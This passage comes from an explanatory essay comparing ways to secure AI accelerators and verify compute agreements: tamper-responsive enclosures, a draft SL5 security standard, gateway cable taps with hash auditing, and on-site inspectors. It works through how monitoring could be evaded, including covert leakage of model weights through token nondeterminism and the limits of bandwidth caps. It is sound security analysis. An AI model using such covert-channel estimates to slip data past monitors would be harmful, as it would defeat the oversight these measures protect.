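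They are right that an enclosure only has to make cheating too expensive for most actors, but their example is poor. They say that inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention made secret violations more expensive, but the treaty has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme after signing it.

### Secret designs and open tests

IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their enclosures detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this is because attackers have a greater advantage in hardware security than in cryptography, so manufacturers rely partly on secrecy. Secrecy does slow attackers, who must use up some devices to learn the layout, and effort scoring counts this in the enclosure's favor.

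The benefit is much smaller when the attacker owns the devices. A state with thousands of enclosures can sacrifice a few dozen to study them, and it may have helped to design them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could steer the design towards a weakness that only it knows about, such as vulnerability to a particular kind of laser attack. A treaty partner cannot rule this out if the design is secret.

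Open testing finds some weaknesses early. Petrie and Aarne cite Raspberry Pi's public challenge to break into its RP2350 microcontroller. The company paid several winners and published their methods, so it could fix the flaws in later versions. Sealed racks are harder to fix once thousands are in service, which is a good reason to hold such a contest before mass production.

The best compromise is probably to publish the design and keep secret only what differs between units, such as the mesh layout and any key derived from the wall. Each party to a treaty could then choose its own attack team, and every team would work from the same complete documents.

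### The SL5 draft standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, combines tamper protection with guarded buildings. Its name refers to Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

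The draft requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, but leaves the mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment. It says only that the response "may include zeroization", so an enclosure that only detects a breach and raises an alarm could apparently comply.

The draft requires the organisation to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host computer cannot read protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity and that it rejects unsigned firmware. The draft also requires inspection with X-rays and electrical tests, but it does not require an attempt to break in through a tamper-responsive wall.

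Its requirements for the building are much more specific and adapt the rules that US intelligence agencies use for secure rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and people must enter through pairs of interlocking doors. At least two cleared people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is accessible outside locked containers, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away.

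Someone with tools at an open rack can do a lot in five minutes, and an authorized insider may not set off an alarm. An enclosure that erases its keys within milliseconds protects against both. Guards still make it hard for an attacker to bring in laboratory equipment or work undisturbed for days.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the shielded racks that they require for the most sensitive models need to meet the full 100-decibel specification.

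They also require a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that a thief could not send out a whole model even if every other defence failed. For copying a one-terabyte model to take a year, the limit would have to be:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 250 kilobits per second

That allows about 8,000 tokens (the units of text a model produces) per second, at four bytes per token. This may be enough for internal research but is far too little for a public chatbot.

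The draft lets the organisation's own security chief certify the site, but lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. Self-certification may be acceptable for a company protecting its own models. A treaty partner would need an outside inspector, because the company or its government may be cheating.

### Taps on every cable

Some researchers would put the monitoring at the edge of the data centre and leave the accelerators unsealed. In the 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues, all outside traffic passes through a gateway. The gateway overwrites parts of each message's header that could hide information, using random numbers that the owner and the inspector generate jointly. It releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information. It then computes hashes, short digests that change if the data changes, and sends only these to the inspector.

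The owner keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the owner must produce the matching data and show in a secure facility that the declared computation gives those results. If the owner misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

The main attraction is that the two sides do not need a processor they both trust. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave. A guarantee processor has to satisfy both sides. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that found that no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable adversary has not altered a chip during design or manufacture.

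The taps leave some channels open. AI models do not always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a computation, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 megabits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in less than three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues report good progress towards that. Faked hardware failures could leak only about one kilobit a day.

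More basically, the gateway monitors what leaves the building, not what the accelerators do, so a secret computation with a very short answer could still succeed. The proposal also needs hardware tests. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

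### Inspectors on site

The taps work only if they cover every way data can leave, including hidden radio links and signals on power lines. Cankaya and colleagues assume somebody physically monitors the building and do not try to solve that problem.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what such monitoring could involve. All accelerators above an agreed amount would be kept in declared facilities, where inspectors would have continuing access to the chips. Cameras, power meters and network measurements would monitor the work, along with any checks built into the chips. If doubts remained, the operator would switch the hardware off and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

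Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient for declared sites, and it is also the more familiar approach. They compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only four include verification mechanisms on the chip. They leave out legal objections and sovereignty disputes, which may be the hardest part of keeping foreign inspectors in a rival's data centre.

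Supporters of sealed hardware reply that guarding the building depends on continued access. A state that leaves the agreement can expel the inspectors, cover the cameras and unplug the taps in a day. The other parties would know at once, but the accelerators would keep running at full speed. An enclosure that disables its accelerators when someone tampers with it keeps working after the inspectors have left. It also stays with the hardware, so it can protect a rack that someone has moved out of the guarded room.

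This advantage is smaller than it looks, because enclosures also need visits for repairs and re-sealing. If the visits stop, however, enclosed accelerators gradually fail and stay out of service, while open ones can still be repaired with new parts. Neither approach helps find accelerators that a state never declared.

### Choosing between them

Guarding costs roughly the same for a small site as for a large one. Suppose four guards have to be present day and night. That takes about 20 employees, who cost $3 million a year at $150,000 each, or $15 million over five years. This is 19 per cent of the hardware's price for a site with ten Vera Rubin racks, 1 per cent for a site with about 190, and about 0.05 per cent for a gigawatt data centre with $32 billion of racks. Enclosures cost about the same per rack everywhere, so they become more attractive if an agreement has to cover many small sites.

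Ansari grades governance mechanisms from currently deployable to speculative, and places on-chip metering, including designs with an enclosed guarantee processor, among those that still need research and development. By the same grading, guards and cameras are deployable now. Cable taps probably belong in between, since Cankaya and colleagues would build them mostly from existing parts.

| Approach | Most useful against | Main gap | Cost | Readiness | Effect on operations |
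|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded rooms and cameras | Thieves, and covert cheating at declared sites | Ends when the state expels the inspectors | Mostly per site | Available now | Escorts and searches, but ordinary repairs |
| Cable taps | Covert use of a declared data centre | Secret work with short results | Low for hardware, plus long-term data storage | Simulated in part | Slight delay, and records of every job |
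| Tamper-evident enclosure | Covert tampering | Does not stop theft or an open breach of the agreement | 2 to 10 person-years to develop, plus inspections | Near term | New seals after each repair |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Theft, and open breach if it disables the chips | Unknown strength against states | Unknown | Needs a working prototype | Restricted repairs and some false trips |

A company that fears theft should guard the room first and add tamper-responsive enclosures as they become available. The guarded room keeps most attackers away from the hardware, so the enclosure mainly has to stop an insider or a brief intrusion. When a state wants to appear compliant, inspectors, cable taps and tamper-evident seals can handle most of the verification without any device that destroys accelerators.

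A state that openly breaks its commitments is the hardest attacker for an enclosure to resist, because the state then controls the building and its guards and can take as long as it likes. An enclosure meant for this case has to pass attack tests that assume the room around it provides no protection.
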